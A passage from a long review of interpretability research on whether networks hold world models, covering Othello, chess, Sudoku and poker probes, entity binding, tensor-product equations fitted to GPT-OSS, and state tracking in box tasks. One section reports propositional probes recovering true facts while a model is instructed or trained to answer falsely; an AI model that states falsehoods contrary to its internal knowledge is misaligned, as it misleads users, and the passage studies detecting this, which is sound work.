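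How impressive is 99.6 percent? Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes placing a probe's score between a floor, which simple information about the input can already achieve, and a ceiling, which all of the input could achieve:

share recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In Othello, a probe could reach 100 percent accuracy, because the moves determine the board. A baseline that guesses each square's most common state at that point in the game reaches 61.8 percent, and the probe closes 99 percent of the gap between that and 100 percent. A stricter baseline would include which squares the players have filled and who filled them, since a network can track this without computing any flips. With relative labels, the probe already reached 90.9 percent at the earliest layer tested, so a good part of the score may be easy to obtain.

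Nanda and colleagues also made edits simpler by adding a multiple of a square's "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the activations. Errors averaged 0.10 after they changed a disc's owner and 0.02 after they erased a disc, compared with about 2.7 without an edit.

Another direction marks the discs that a move has just flipped. Subtracting this direction for one disc reduced the errors, measured against the board without that flip, from 1.69 to 0.49. So the network represents some changes to the board as well as the resulting positions.

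The network's board representation doesn't explain everything it does. From about the thirtieth move, the legal moves sometimes appear in an earlier layer than the complete board, which suggests that the network can find them without first working out the whole board. But editing the board representation late in the game still changed the predicted moves correctly, with 0.11 errors instead of 1.99. A later section discusses whether the network relies mainly on a board or on a "bag of heuristics".

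### Squares, colours and rows

An ordinary linear probe for Othello has 192 separate directions, one for each combination of a square and a state. This list doesn't show that "D5 is mine" and "D5 is yours" concern the same square, or that "D5 is mine" and "C4 is mine" concern the same state. A knowledge graph would show both, with triples such as (D5, has state, mine).

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, looked for this shared structure. Their probe learns a vector r for each square and a vector f for each state. It also learns a linear map that turns the activations into a table of numbers B. It then scores each combination of square s and state c:

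score(s, c) = rₛᵀ B f꜀

In the ideal case, B is the sum, over all squares, of each square's vector multiplied by the vector for its current state. Multiplying B by the vector for D5 then mostly cancels the terms for the other squares and leaves the state of D5, much as a query to a graph would return it.

With 52 numbers per square and two per state, this probe was 99 percent accurate. It used 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the ordinary probe. When the ordinary probe was compressed to about the same size by a standard method that didn't separate squares from states, it was only 85 percent accurate. The division therefore reflects real structure in the directions. Edits made through the factored probe left almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once.

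The square vectors also form a rough map of the board. About 60 percent of the vectors closest to a square's own belong to its neighbours on the board. The distance between two squares in rows and columns explains 54 percent of the variation in how similar their vectors are. It explains 24 percent when the probe is trained on the same boards but with random codes in place of the network's activations, so some of the map comes from patterns in the boards themselves.

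Lee and colleagues claim that the network's linear directions can be rewritten in terms of squares and colours. This is the closest that work on Othello comes to finding an ontology in a network, but the researchers supplied the division into squares and colours themselves, and they don't claim that the network computes with these factors.

A network may also divide up its world in a way people would not expect. For *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained a network on step-by-step solutions to 2.7 million Sudoku puzzles, and it solved 97.5 percent of new ones. Probes for the digit in each cell never exceeded about 80 percent accuracy, but probes for whether a digit already appeared in a given row, column or box made no errors in the middle layers.

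The rules of Sudoku explain this. A digit can go in an empty cell only if it is missing from that cell's row, column and box, so a solver needs those facts more than it needs to know which cell holds which digit. When the researchers edited the activations to indicate that a digit was already in all three, the network's first choice of move changed in 99 percent of cases. Probing only the cells would have suggested that the network had a mediocre model of the puzzle.

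### Chess, and a game with hidden cards

The championship network's poor results left open whether networks form a clear model of the board only when the training games are random. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected instead that the network had trained on too few games. He trained networks on 16 million chess games played by people online, fed in one character at a time. The larger network made legal moves 99.8 percent of the time and won 64 percent of its games against the weakest level of the chess program Stockfish.

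A chess square can be empty or hold one of six kinds of piece in either colour, which gives 13 possible states. Linear probes identified the state correctly 99.6 percent of the time on the trained network, compared with 74.7 percent on an untrained one. So training on games played to win can also lead a network to represent the board, if there are enough games.

For the intervention, Karvonen found a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the direction for that piece on that square. If the edit worked, the network's next moves would be legal on a board without the piece. The share of moves that were legal on that board rose from 40.5 percent before the edit to 92 percent after it. The edit was less precise than the Othello edits, and in one example it also blurred the positions of other pawns.

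The chess network represented player skill, which is not part of the board. A probe could tell players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5 percent accuracy, compared with 69.3 percent on an untrained network. In games that began with 20 random moves, adding a "high skill" direction raised the network's win rate from 16.7 to 43.2 percent. The gain was under three percentage points in games from the normal starting position. An ontology based on the rules of chess would not include skill, but skill helps predict a human player's next move, so it is part of the state for this network's task.

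In poker, players can't see each other's cards, so the most a network can have is a set of probabilities for the hidden part of the state. If z is one possible arrangement of the hidden cards, the ideal prediction is

p(next symbol | history) = Σ p(next symbol | z, history) × p(z | history)

where the sum covers every arrangement z. In Othello and chess, the history leaves only one possible board, so the sum has a single term.

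In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a network on more than two million simulated poker hands. A two-layer probe identified the rank of a hand, such as a pair or three of a kind, with about 98 percent accuracy, while a linear probe reached about 80 percent. The rank depends only on visible cards, so the two-layer probe may have computed part of it itself.

A second probe estimated a player's chance of winning while the other players' cards were masked. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.59 with the simulated chances, or about 35 percent of the variation. That could reflect beliefs about the hidden cards, or only the strength of the player's own hand. Kamel and colleagues used probes but did not test edits, so their evidence for a model of the game is much weaker than that from Othello or chess.

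### Two sets of rules in one network

A network trained on varied data may need to learn more than one set of rules. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on equal mixtures of ordinary Othello and one of three variants, without labelling which game each sequence came from.

| Variant | Difference from ordinary Othello |
|---|---|
| NoMidFlip | Only the two outermost trapped discs flip |
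| DelFlank | Trapped discs disappear; a move only has to be next to one of the player's own discs; the starting position differs |
| Iago | The rules are the same, but the symbols for the squares are scrambled |

The networks did not build a separate board for each game. Directions from a probe trained on one game worked almost as well for editing the board in the other. With Iago, the directions for the two games at first looked unrelated, with an average similarity of 0.03, where 1 means identical. A single rotation per layer raised this to 0.98, while the same procedure raised random directions only to 0.68. Rotating the activations during an ordinary game made the network predict the right moves in Iago's scrambled symbols. The network's record of the board therefore has the same structure whatever the squares are called.

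NoMidFlip is harder because the same moves can lead to different boards. If a move traps three discs in a row, all three flip in ordinary Othello, but in NoMidFlip the middle one stays unchanged. Many move sequences are legal in both games. For these, the best prediction weights the legal moves on each board by the probability that its game is the one being played.

Chawla and colleagues found that part of the fourth layer marks the squares on which the two boards differ, and part of the fifth passes this information on. They then steered these parts on sequences that fitted both games. Without steering, ordinary Othello received 48 percent of the probability given to moves legal in only one of the games. Steering could raise this share to 68 percent or lower it to 1 percent, while steering a comparable part of the fifth layer had no effect. The network thus uses most of its record of the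 board for both games and a small mechanism to settle the differences.

With DelFlank, the network settles on one game early. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, only about 19 would still follow the rules of ordinary Othello at move 10. On sequences that fit both games, probes recovered the ordinary board with about 99 percent accuracy but the DelFlank board with only 67 percent. Pushing the second layer's activations towards DelFlank raised accuracy on the DelFlank board to 77 percent. The network seems to represent both boards only when doing so often helps it during training.

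### Detecting broken rules

A network can represent the board correctly and still make illegal moves. When Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, had Othello-GPT generate 1,000 complete games, 115 of them contained an illegal move. This is far worse than the 0.01 percent error rate suggests, because they sampled each move in proportion to its probability instead of always taking the most probable one, and because each game has many moves. Othello-GPT therefore lacks *soundness*, the property of never producing an illegal move.

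Cao and colleagues asked whether the network's activations show when a move breaks the rules. They took real games, replaced one move with an illegal one, and recorded the activations at that move. They used three kinds of illegal move: placing a disc on an occupied square, placing a disc that traps nothing, and making a move that would be legal only for the other player.

The measure of success was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen violation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen legal move, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A linear probe trained on labelled examples reached 0.94. A second probe, which classified moves as legal or as one of the three kinds of violation, was right 78 percent of the time. It did worst on occupied squares, although that rule is the easiest for a person to check.

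They also built a detector that needs no examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the activations z move from one turn to the next:

dₜ = ‖zₜ − zₜ₋₁‖

The detector compares the length of each step with the usual length at that point in legal games, then compares the four steps starting at the suspect move with the four before it. Illegal moves tend to coincide with unusually short steps. The detector's AUROC was about 0.68 overall, 0.76 for moves that trap no discs, and 0.60 for moves onto occupied squares.

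The detector is too weak for practical use. At the threshold the researchers chose, it caught 66 percent of violations and flagged 32 percent of legal moves. If one move in a hundred were illegal, about 98 percent of its alarms would be false. It also can't classify a move until three more have been played.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. Measuring the steps in one helped somewhat, with the best of eight designs raising the AUROC to about 0.75.

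These results show that activations differ after legal and illegal moves, but not that the difference affects which moves the network plays. To test that, researchers would have to shift the activations towards a particular violation and check whether the network commits it, which Cao and colleagues leave to future work. Other researchers try to read the rules from single neurons, as in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), discussed in a later section.

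### State, change and use

Of the three tests set out at the start, Othello-GPT passes the test for state, because a simple probe recovers the board from it far more accurately than from an untrained network, and no weighted sum of the moves could determine all the disc flips. It also passes the test for use, because edits to its internal representation of the board change its moves as the rules predict. The chess network passes both tests, though the edits are less precise, and so does the Sudoku network if the state consists of rows, columns and boxes. The poker network has passed at most the test for state.

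The test for change is harder to judge. After each new move, probes find the right board, including the discs that the move left alone. In that sense the network predicts the result of an action, but it does so by processing the whole list of moves again. Nanda and colleagues point out that a network of this design can't repeatedly update one board into the next, because that would take as many layers as there are moves. The experiments described here edit the current board and check which moves the network predicts are legal on it. They don't then play a move and check that the next board follows from the edited one. A planner needs to be able to work out that next board, since it has to apply its rules to states that have not happened.

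Board games are also about the most favourable setting a researcher could choose. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) recommends chess because the exact state is known and every move has one fixed result. Othello-GPT trained on 20 million games that all followed the same few rules, and it had nothing else to learn. The researchers knew every fact that could belong to the state, so they could label each square for a probe and compute the right answer for each edit. A story about a robot and a locked door lacks these advantages, because it may never mention who last held the key and no fixed set of rules covers everything that could happen to the door.

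## Do language models represent entities and relations in symbol-like form?

In a knowledge graph, the triple (robot1, holds, key1) shows who holds what because each entity has its own position in the triple. A language model has to express the same fact in vectors, which are lists of numbers, and the simplest way to combine two vectors is to add them. If the vector for "cats" is (2, 1) and the vector for "dogs" is (1, 3), their sum is (3, 4) in either order. Adding a vector for "chase" doesn't make the order matter, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" get the same vector. Cognitive scientists call this the *binding problem*. A network needs some way to record which word goes with which position, or which property with which object.

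Language models can usually identify who chased whom in a sentence, so they evidently distinguish the roles that entities play. It is less clear whether they do this as a graph does, with entities and relations as separate parts that combine freely.

### Binding a word to a role

In 1987 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a solution called the *tensor product representation*. It divides a structure into *fillers*, such as "cats", and *roles*, such as "subject", and gives each its own vector. To bind a filler to a role, one multiplies every number in the filler by every number in the role, which produces a grid. Let the subject role be (1, 1) and the object role (1, −1). Leaving out the verb, "cats chase dogs" becomes

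```
cats ⊗ subject     dogs ⊗ object         sum
    2   2              1  -1            3   1
    1   1              3  -3            4  -2
```

The same steps for "dogs chase cats" give a grid with rows (3, −1) and (4, 2), so the two sentences now have different codes.

To find the subject, one multiplies each row of the sum by the subject role entry by entry, adds the products within the row, and divides by 2, the role's squared length. The rows give (3 + 1) / 2 = 2 and (4 − 2) / 2 = 1, so the subject is (2, 1), the vector for "cats". The same steps with the object role give (3 − 1) / 2 = 1 and (4 + 2) / 2 = 3, so the object is (1, 3), the vector for "dogs".

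This simple recipe works because the two role vectors are at right angles. Roles that aren't at right angles still allow exact recovery, with a slightly longer calculation, as long as no role is a weighted sum of the others. At most two roles can meet this condition when each role vector has two numbers, so adding a verb role would require a third number in each vector or introduce some error.

A network could instead have a separate vector for each pairing of a word with a position, such as "cats-as-subject". This also solves the binding problem, but every new pairing would need its own vector, and the vector for "cats" as a subject need not resemble the one for "cats" as an object. Researchers can distinguish the two schemes by testing combinations that their analysis has not covered.

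### Binding identifiers

A simpler scheme works if the two things to be bound sit at different places in the text. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied short passages, such as one that places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They proposed that the model adds a tag to each name and a matching tag to the country that goes with it:

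activations at "Alice" = vector for Alice + name tag 0

activations at "France" = vector for France + country tag 0

Bob and Thailand each get a tag numbered 1. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country whose tag matches his. Feng and Steinhardt call these tags *binding IDs*. They work rather like the label "key1" in a graph, which has no meaning of its own and only links facts about the same key.

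They tested this on a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters. When they replaced the activations at "France" with those from a different country at the same position in another passage, the model placed Alice in the new country and still placed Bob in his original one. They then estimated the difference between tags 0 and 1 by averaging over many passages, so that the effects of particular names and countries mostly cancelled out. Adding and subtracting this difference swaps the tags without changing the words.

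| Tags swapped | Accuracy, first person | Accuracy, second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| On the countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| On the names | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| On both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The last row is the most convincing evidence. A swap on one side alone might simply have damaged the activations, but a second swap on the other side restores the matching pairs and the correct answers. Random vectors of the same kind had almost no effect. Feng and Steinhardt found that every sufficiently large LLaMA and Pythia model they tested used such tags, but they also found a question-answering task in which the model bound entities differently.

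Tags solve the problem only because Alice and France have separate activations. If a single vector were the sum of both people, both countries and their tags, it would be the same no matter who lived where.

### Reading whole facts from the activations

*Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) uses the tags to extract something close to a small knowledge graph. Each of its passages describes two people and gives each person's country, job and favourite food. Simple probes scan the activations of Tulu-2-13B, a version of Llama 2, for names, countries, jobs and foods. A program then pairs each country, job or food with the name whose tag matches best, and outputs a fact such as LivesIn(Greg, Peru).

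Measuring how well two tags match is the hard part. Feng and colleagues erased the tags from a passage about two people, so the model could only guess who lived in which country. They then calculated which small changes to the model's representations of a name and a country would together restore the right answer. Changing 50 of the model's 5,120 dimensions was enough to swap the countries it assigned to the two people.

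They fitted the probes only on template sentences, then tested them on short stories and on Spanish translations of those stories. For comparison, they asked the model about each fact directly. Each score is the number of facts found in both the output and the set of true facts, divided by the number found in either. In the last two columns, the passage began with the instruction "Always answer the opposite."

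| Passages | Asking the model | Probes | Asking, with the instruction | Probes, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Stories | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.76 |

The misleading instruction changed the model's answers but hardly changed the facts in its activations. When Feng and colleagues trained the model to answer falsely in Spanish, its answers scored 0, but the probes still scored 0.68. These results depend on binding, since using a random set of 50 dimensions lowered the probes' score on the templates to 0.33.

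The probes recovered all six facts in 55 percent of the English stories, a less complete result than the averages suggest. Direct questions recovered all six in 93 percent. With three people, the measure did not clearly separate the second person from the third.

The probes also don't detect the relation. Each kind of value appears in only one relation, so the program outputs "LivesIn" whenever it finds a country. A passage that mentioned both where Greg was born and where he lives would need a different method. Only the pairings therefore came from the network, since the researchers supplied the types and relations.

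*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) also finds a subspace for bindings. The subspace shifts from one context to another but keeps its overall structure.

### Several ways to find the same fact

A graph query returns the same triple wherever that triple is in the file. Language models are less consistent, as Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found in *Mixing Mechanisms* when they gave nine models longer lists. In one of their examples, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In a second text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They ran the model on the second text and copied the activations from the end of its question into the run on the first text, just before the layers where the model retrieves its answer. The model's new answer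 to the first question depends on what those activations contain.

| If the copied activations contain | The model should answer |
|---|---|
| the position of the right pair (second) | jam |
| the name in the question (Ann) | ale |
| a pointer to the answer (pie) | pie |

Models use all three. With 20 pairs, position controls the answer near the start and end of the list but accounts for only about 20 percent of answers in the middle, where the position signal doesn't clearly separate a pair from its neighbours. There the model relies more on the name or the pointer. The pointer matters most for questions such as "Who loves tea?", because "tea" comes after "Tim" and the activations at "Tim" can't include information about later words.

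Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote a formula that combines the three signals and compared its predictions with a small Gemma model's answers. The formula scored 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. Position alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than giving every answer equal probability. As they added filler text between the pairs, the name signal weakened and the position signal became less precise, which may be why models tend to lose facts in the middle of long documents.

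"Position" here means a pair's place in the list. Feng and Steinhardt found that altering the model's built-in codes for word position barely changed its answers, so the tags they identified don't simply copy those codes. But later work on propositional probes found that the tags partly reflect order, which fits with a blurred position signal.

### Relations as linear maps

Tags link two entities without representing how they are related. In 2023 Evan Hernandez and colleagues looked for the relation itself, using facts that a model learns in training. They found that for some relations a single linear map does most of the work:

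vector for the object ≈ W × (vector for the subject) + b

For the relation between a country and its capital, the same linear map, with matrix W and offset b, would take France to Paris and Japan to Tokyo. The researchers obtained W by measuring how the model's output responds to small changes in the subject's activations. But for many relations, the model gave the right answers and the linear map did not. A graph stores every relation in the same format, whereas a language model seems to use a simple format for some relations and a more complicated one for others.

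Later researchers adapted the method to find directions for individual concepts. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) used one such adaptation to study who does what in a sentence. They used active, passive and other constructions to place the doer either before or after the person acted on, so that word order could not reveal the role. Linear probes identified the role almost perfectly from the full activations of two Gemma 3 models and one Qwen model.

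The same probes did worse than chance controls on the "verbalizable workspace", a small part of the activations that researchers can translate into words. A tool that reads only this part would list the same concepts whether the model was planning to deceive the user or the user was planning to deceive the model. Pushing the activations along the fitted role direction changed which person the model named, but affected the underlying binding no more than control pushes of equal strength. A direction that changes a model's answer about a relation therefore may not be the one the model uses to work out that relation.

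### Replacing an encoding with an equation

A probe reads one fact from the activations and ignores everything else in them. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, set a harder test, in which they discard the activations altogether and put the output of an equation in their place. The equation is a tensor product representation with a linear map that turns the grid into a list of the right length:

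encoding = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here fᵢ and rᵢ are the vectors for each filler and its role. In their method, DISCOVER, the researchers choose which fillers and roles to look for, then adjust all the vectors, W and b to bring the equation's output as close as possible to the network's encodings. They then feed that output to the rest of the network and check whether it still gives the right answer. The fitting uses only the encodings, so it doesn't directly optimize for right answers.

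They started with small networks that copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. They defined each letter's role as its position counted from both ends of the list. Across the twelve combinations of four network designs and three tasks, the networks' average accuracy with the equation was above 99 percent in eleven and 97.3 percent in the other.

When every letter had the same role, the equation contained no order and the networks could not do these tasks. But the orderless equation worked fairly well for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, which don't need to remember the original order. A scheme that identified each letter's position by its neighbours did worse than counting from both ends, although it had 729 roles to fit instead of 21. So the equation's success doesn't come merely from having many adjustable numbers.

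McCoy and colleagues then studied seven language models: GPT-OSS-20b, Gemma-3-27b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B, Llama-3.1-8b, Pythia-12b and GPT-2-XL. They examined the activations at the full stop, where one vector could have encoded the whole sentence. Simple tags like those that link Alice to France would not be enough there. The researchers trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the sentence from this vector, then gave the decoder the vector produced by the equation instead.

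For sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the decoder reconstructed every sentence perfectly from an equation with roles for subject, verb and object. For lists of three to five nouns, it did about as well with the equation as with the real activations. For more complicated sentences, it often did much better with the equation. On the middle layer of GPT-OSS, it reconstructed 71 percent of sentences from the real activations and 96 percent from the equation.

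McCoy and colleagues argue that the model holds a noisy version of the structure and that the equation removes the noise. This is plausible because the decoder learned only from the noisy version. But the researchers also give the equation every word and its exact position, so it may restore details that the model had lost.

### GPT-OSS in four domains

A decoder built by the researchers can't show that the language model itself uses this structure, so McCoy and colleagues replaced activations in GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, with the equation's output. They did this in all 25 layers, at every token that could differ between problems, and then let the model answer. The tasks were arithmetic, such as 7 + −6 × 3; logical syllogisms; predicting the output of short Python programs; and rewriting sentences in the passive, in the present tense or as questions.

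GPT-OSS by itself got 76 percent of the syllogisms right, 94 percent of the passives, and more than 96 percent on each of the other four tasks. When the best equation replaced its activations, its accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of these figures on every task, with the largest drop in arithmetic.

In that equation, the encoding of each token includes all the tokens before it. In "The spy helped the poet", the encoding at "poet" contains "spy" in a role that means roughly "subject noun, relative to the object noun". Equations in which each token encoded only itself did less well, so the model apparently encodes several words in each vector.

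The equation also lets the researchers make precise edits by subtracting the part for one filler and role and adding the part for another. To turn "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" into "the doctor helped the clever lawyer", they subtract "clever" as subject adjective and add "clever" as object adjective, at every token whose encoding should include it. The model then continues as if the second sentence had been its input.

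| Domain | Edit | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | change a number | 97.8 |
| Arithmetic | swap two numbers | 97.8 |
| Code | change a letter in a list | 99 |
| Code | change which function the program calls | 95 |
| Code | move a letter to another list | 95 |
| Language | move an adjective from object to subject | 98 |
| Language | move a relative clause from object to subject | 95.8 |
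| Language | move a prepositional phrase from object to subject | 89.2 |

Most of these examples are better than average. The success rate across 31 kinds of edit, including edits to syllogisms, was 90.3 percent. Moving a relative clause is demanding because one of the verbs in the answer also has to change from singular to plural.

Editing only the word itself worked almost as well for replacing it, but much less well for moving it. A word's identity therefore seems to be encoded mostly at that word, and its place in the structure across the tokens that follow.

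### Unseen combinations

An equation with enough adjustable numbers could still fit the data by storing "cats-as-subject" as a single unit. To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues withheld some combinations while fitting the equation. For example, the fitting data might include "scientist" in other positions but never as a subject. If the network has a separate, unrelated vector for each pairing, fitting the other sentences won't help the equation predict the vector for "scientist" as a subject.

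They compared the results with random guessing under generous assumptions. Suppose an example contains *n* unseen pairs, the equation gets all the other words right, and the leftover words are known. Placing those words at random then has a 1 in *n*! chance of being correct, which is 1 in 2 for two pairs and 1 in 120 for five.

With two unseen pairs, GPT-OSS reached 94 percent accuracy on syllogisms and 100 percent on code and all three language tasks. These problems followed simpler templates than the earlier ones, so the scores are not comparable with the model's usual accuracy. GPT-OSS reached only 43 percent on arithmetic, below the guess. With five unseen pairs at the full stop, the equations for Gemma, Llama and OLMo reached 86 to 90 percent.

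Those last figures depend on a penalty that pushes the equation to use fewer dimensions. Without it, all three fell to zero, presumably because the equation stored each pair separately. But the penalty can't create regularities that the network lacks. When the researchers built networks without systematic binding, the method failed on unseen pairs.

The withheld pairs were new to the equation but presumably not to the language models, which would have seen "scientist" as a subject many times. Networks often do badly when a combination is new to the network itself. McCoy and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as a subject made errors when it appeared as an object. They suggest that a network may develop a systematic code only for the combinations it has seen in training. By contrast, an engineer who adds an entity to a graph can immediately use it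 in any permitted relation.

### Who chooses the roles?

The researchers chose the roles, as they did for the factored probe in Othello. A successful fit shows that the chosen roles contain at least the information the network needs, but they may contain more. For example, if a network records positions only from the left, an equation that uses positions from both ends will also fit it perfectly. The same roles worked for all 25 layers of GPT-OSS, although McCoy and colleagues think the layers probably encode different things.

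They reply that they wanted to know how networks represent structure, so they chose domains where people already have a good idea of the structure. In 2020, they had applied a version that finds its own roles to smaller networks. They don't claim that networks compute tensor products. They also don't claim that this form is the right one among several related schemes, since their equation can imitate all the major ones. Because about one edit in ten fails, they conclude that the networks implement symbols only approximately.

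The experiments seem to provide strong evidence that GPT-OSS has reusable parts for words and positions, and that its answers depend on them. They provide much weaker evidence for any particular list of roles, which an ontology would need.

### The structure of the sentence or of the world

"The spy helped the poet" and "The poet was helped by the spy" describe the same event. An encoding of the sentence would have a different subject in each case, while an encoding of the event would have the same helper. Most of the roles in DISCOVER describe the text rather than the events it describes.

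The structure represented at the full stop seems to be little more than word order. For complicated sentences, roles based on a word's position, counted from both ends of the sentence, worked much better than grammatical roles in all seven models, even when the decoder had to produce a grammatical analysis. In GPT-OSS's language tasks, grammatical roles worked best, but roles based on word order came close.

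McCoy and colleagues tested whether their edits to GPT-OSS only shift words along the sentence. In "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian", moving "popular" to "librarian" takes it from the fifth word to the eighth. In "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian", the same move covers the same distance but between different grammatical positions. If the model recorded only word order, an edit made for one sentence should also work on the other. Edits succeeded at least 94 percent of the time on the sentence structure they were made for, and at most 7 percent of the time on the other. The contrast was weaker with relative clauses, where mismatched edits succeeded up to 61 percent of the time. So the edits change grammatical structure, though word order plays some part.

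In other experiments, the representations resemble a graph of current facts about the world a text describes more than a copy of the text. Dawlah and colleagues recovered the same roles from active and passive sentences. The tags in Tulu group people correctly in "Greg and Laura live in Peru and Italy respectively", where sentence boundaries don't help, and two expressions for the same person share a tag. The propositional probes extract the same facts from a template, a story and a Spanish translation.

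All of these passages still state the facts that the researchers look for, at least indirectly, and none of those facts changes during the passage. In "The robot unlocked the door", an equation with roles for subject, verb and object represents the robot, the unlocking and the door, but it has no role for the door's new state. A model has to infer that state to predict that the robot can now walk through.

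## Do language models update their record of entities as events unfold?

Suppose that in a story, a key is in a drawer, and a page later a robot takes it. A planner would delete the fact that the key is in the drawer and add the fact that the robot has it. Most current language models read from left to right, so later text cannot change the activations they have already computed at the word "drawer". Such a model could carry a corrected record forward as it reads, or it could work out where the key is only when someone asks.

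### Beakers and rooms

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, found early evidence that language models update their record of entities. They fine-tuned two language models, BART and T5, on two kinds of text. One kind listed the coloured liquids in a row of beakers and then gave instructions to pour, drain or mix them. The other came from text games in which a player walks through rooms, opens chests and picks up keys.

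A linear probe correctly predicted the final contents of about 75 percent of beakers from the activations at the words describing their initial contents. Assuming that nothing had changed gave the right answer for 63 percent, and the best probe on an untrained network was right for 65 percent. In the games, the probe got every fact right for 95 to 97 percent of entities, compared with 82 percent for always guessing the most common outcome. It recovered complete states less often, at best 14 percent of the beaker states and 54 percent of the game states.

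The intervention is stronger evidence. Two texts began with the same beakers, but the first text ended with the first beaker being drained, and the second text ended with the second beaker being drained. In the first text's activations, the researchers replaced the part for the second beaker with activations from the second text. Neither text described two empty beakers, but after this change T5's next instruction suited two empty beakers 75 percent of the time, compared with 38 and 29 percent for the unmixed texts.

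But BART and T5 process the whole passage before they generate any text, and their activations at each word can depend on later words. This is how the activations at the opening description of a beaker could encode its final contents. A left-to-right model would have to store an updated record somewhere else.

### Seven boxes

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines whether left-to-right models, mainly CodeLlama-13B, update a record of entities as they read. Each text in the task lists the objects in seven boxes, describes up to twelve changes, and stops partway through a sentence about one box. A version with three boxes might read: "The key is in Box 0, the cup is in Box 1, and the jar and the lamp are in Box 2. Put the coin into Box 1. Remove the lamp from Box 2. Move the key in Box 0 to Box 1. Box 1 contains the". The right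 answer is the cup, the coin and the key.

They tested two pairs of competing hypotheses, one about what the model does while reading and the other about what it does once the text names a box.

| Hypothesis | What probes should find |
|---|---|
| The model keeps a record of every box as it reads | The contents of all seven boxes, whichever box the last sentence names |
| The model gathers facts only when the text names a box | The contents of that box alone |
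| It applies the changes to that box in order, layer by layer | The box's earlier contents in earlier layers |
| It processes those changes in parallel | Earlier and final contents in about the same layers |

To decide between the first two, they trained three kinds of linear probe on the activations at the final "the", with a separate probe for each of 100 possible objects. They measured accuracy only on objects that the text mentions.

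| Probe | Question about each object | Accuracy, CodeLlama-13B | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Which box is it in, if any? | below 0.3 | 0.12 |
| Local | Is it in the box just named? | nearly 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Mention | Does the text mention it? | high | 0.5 |

The model therefore seems to gather the facts about one box when the next words depend on them. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern. Tang and colleagues also looked for running records at the box numbers within each change and found little. When several changes affected the same box, its earlier contents did not appear in earlier layers, which is evidence against the model processing the changes in order.

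The gap between 0.3 and 0.9 exaggerates the difference, because most objects are not in the box just named, so a local probe can score well by usually predicting that an object is absent. By a stricter count, the local probes found 63 percent of the objects in the box, and 57 percent of the objects they predicted to be there were there. The models also did the task badly. CodeLlama listed a non-empty box's exact contents at most 29 percent of the time. After one relevant change, Llama's accuracy was 91 percent with two worked examples in the prompt but 29 percent without them. The probing used prompts without examples, and a model that is doing the task well might keep a better record.

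### A tag on removed objects

A language model tracks an object added to a box much as it binds names to countries in a passage where nothing changes. It finds the object's position in the text and copies the name from there. Removing an object is harder to track because its name stays in the text, where the model could still copy it.

Tang and colleagues compared texts that did and did not describe an object being removed from a box. When the text described a removal, the model ranked the removed object lower as a possible next word, relative to the other objects. The effect was weaker but still appeared when the object was removed from a different box than the one in the final sentence.

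The researchers then trained probes to tell whether an object was in a box, had left it, or had never been there. In a sentence such as "Remove the lamp from Box 2", the probes could detect the removal at both "lamp" and "2". Erasing this information at "lamp" made the model list the lamp again, but erasing it at "2" did not. The model therefore uses a tag at "lamp" that marks the lamp as removed without tying the removal to Box 2.

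The original task could not expose this flaw because each object existed only once, so suppressing it everywhere gave the right answer. Tang and colleagues wrote three new kinds of text in which a tag on the object alone should cause mistakes. They measured how often the model wrongly left the object out, and how many of those mistakes they could fix by cancelling the tag in one layer.

| Example | Wrongly left out, CodeLlama / Llama (%) | Repaired, CodeLlama / Llama (%) |
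|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. Someone says to remove it from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84 / 49 | 66 / 59 |
| Box 0 and Box 3 each hold a pill. Someone removes the one in Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56 / 27 | 73 / 74 |
| Someone removes the peach from Box 1, then puts it in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62 / 1 | 24 / 50 |

The first case is a slightly unfair test, since a person might assume that the speaker had named the wrong box and remove the hat anyway. The two pills are a better test. A model with this flaw could read that the robot took a brass key from the drawer and then omit an identical key that is still on its hook.

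Cancelling the tag helps less with the peach because the model also has to get the order of the two events right. Llama almost never made this mistake, so its repair rate is based on only a few cases. The larger model evidently has some way for a later event to override the tag.

### Networks that combine changes

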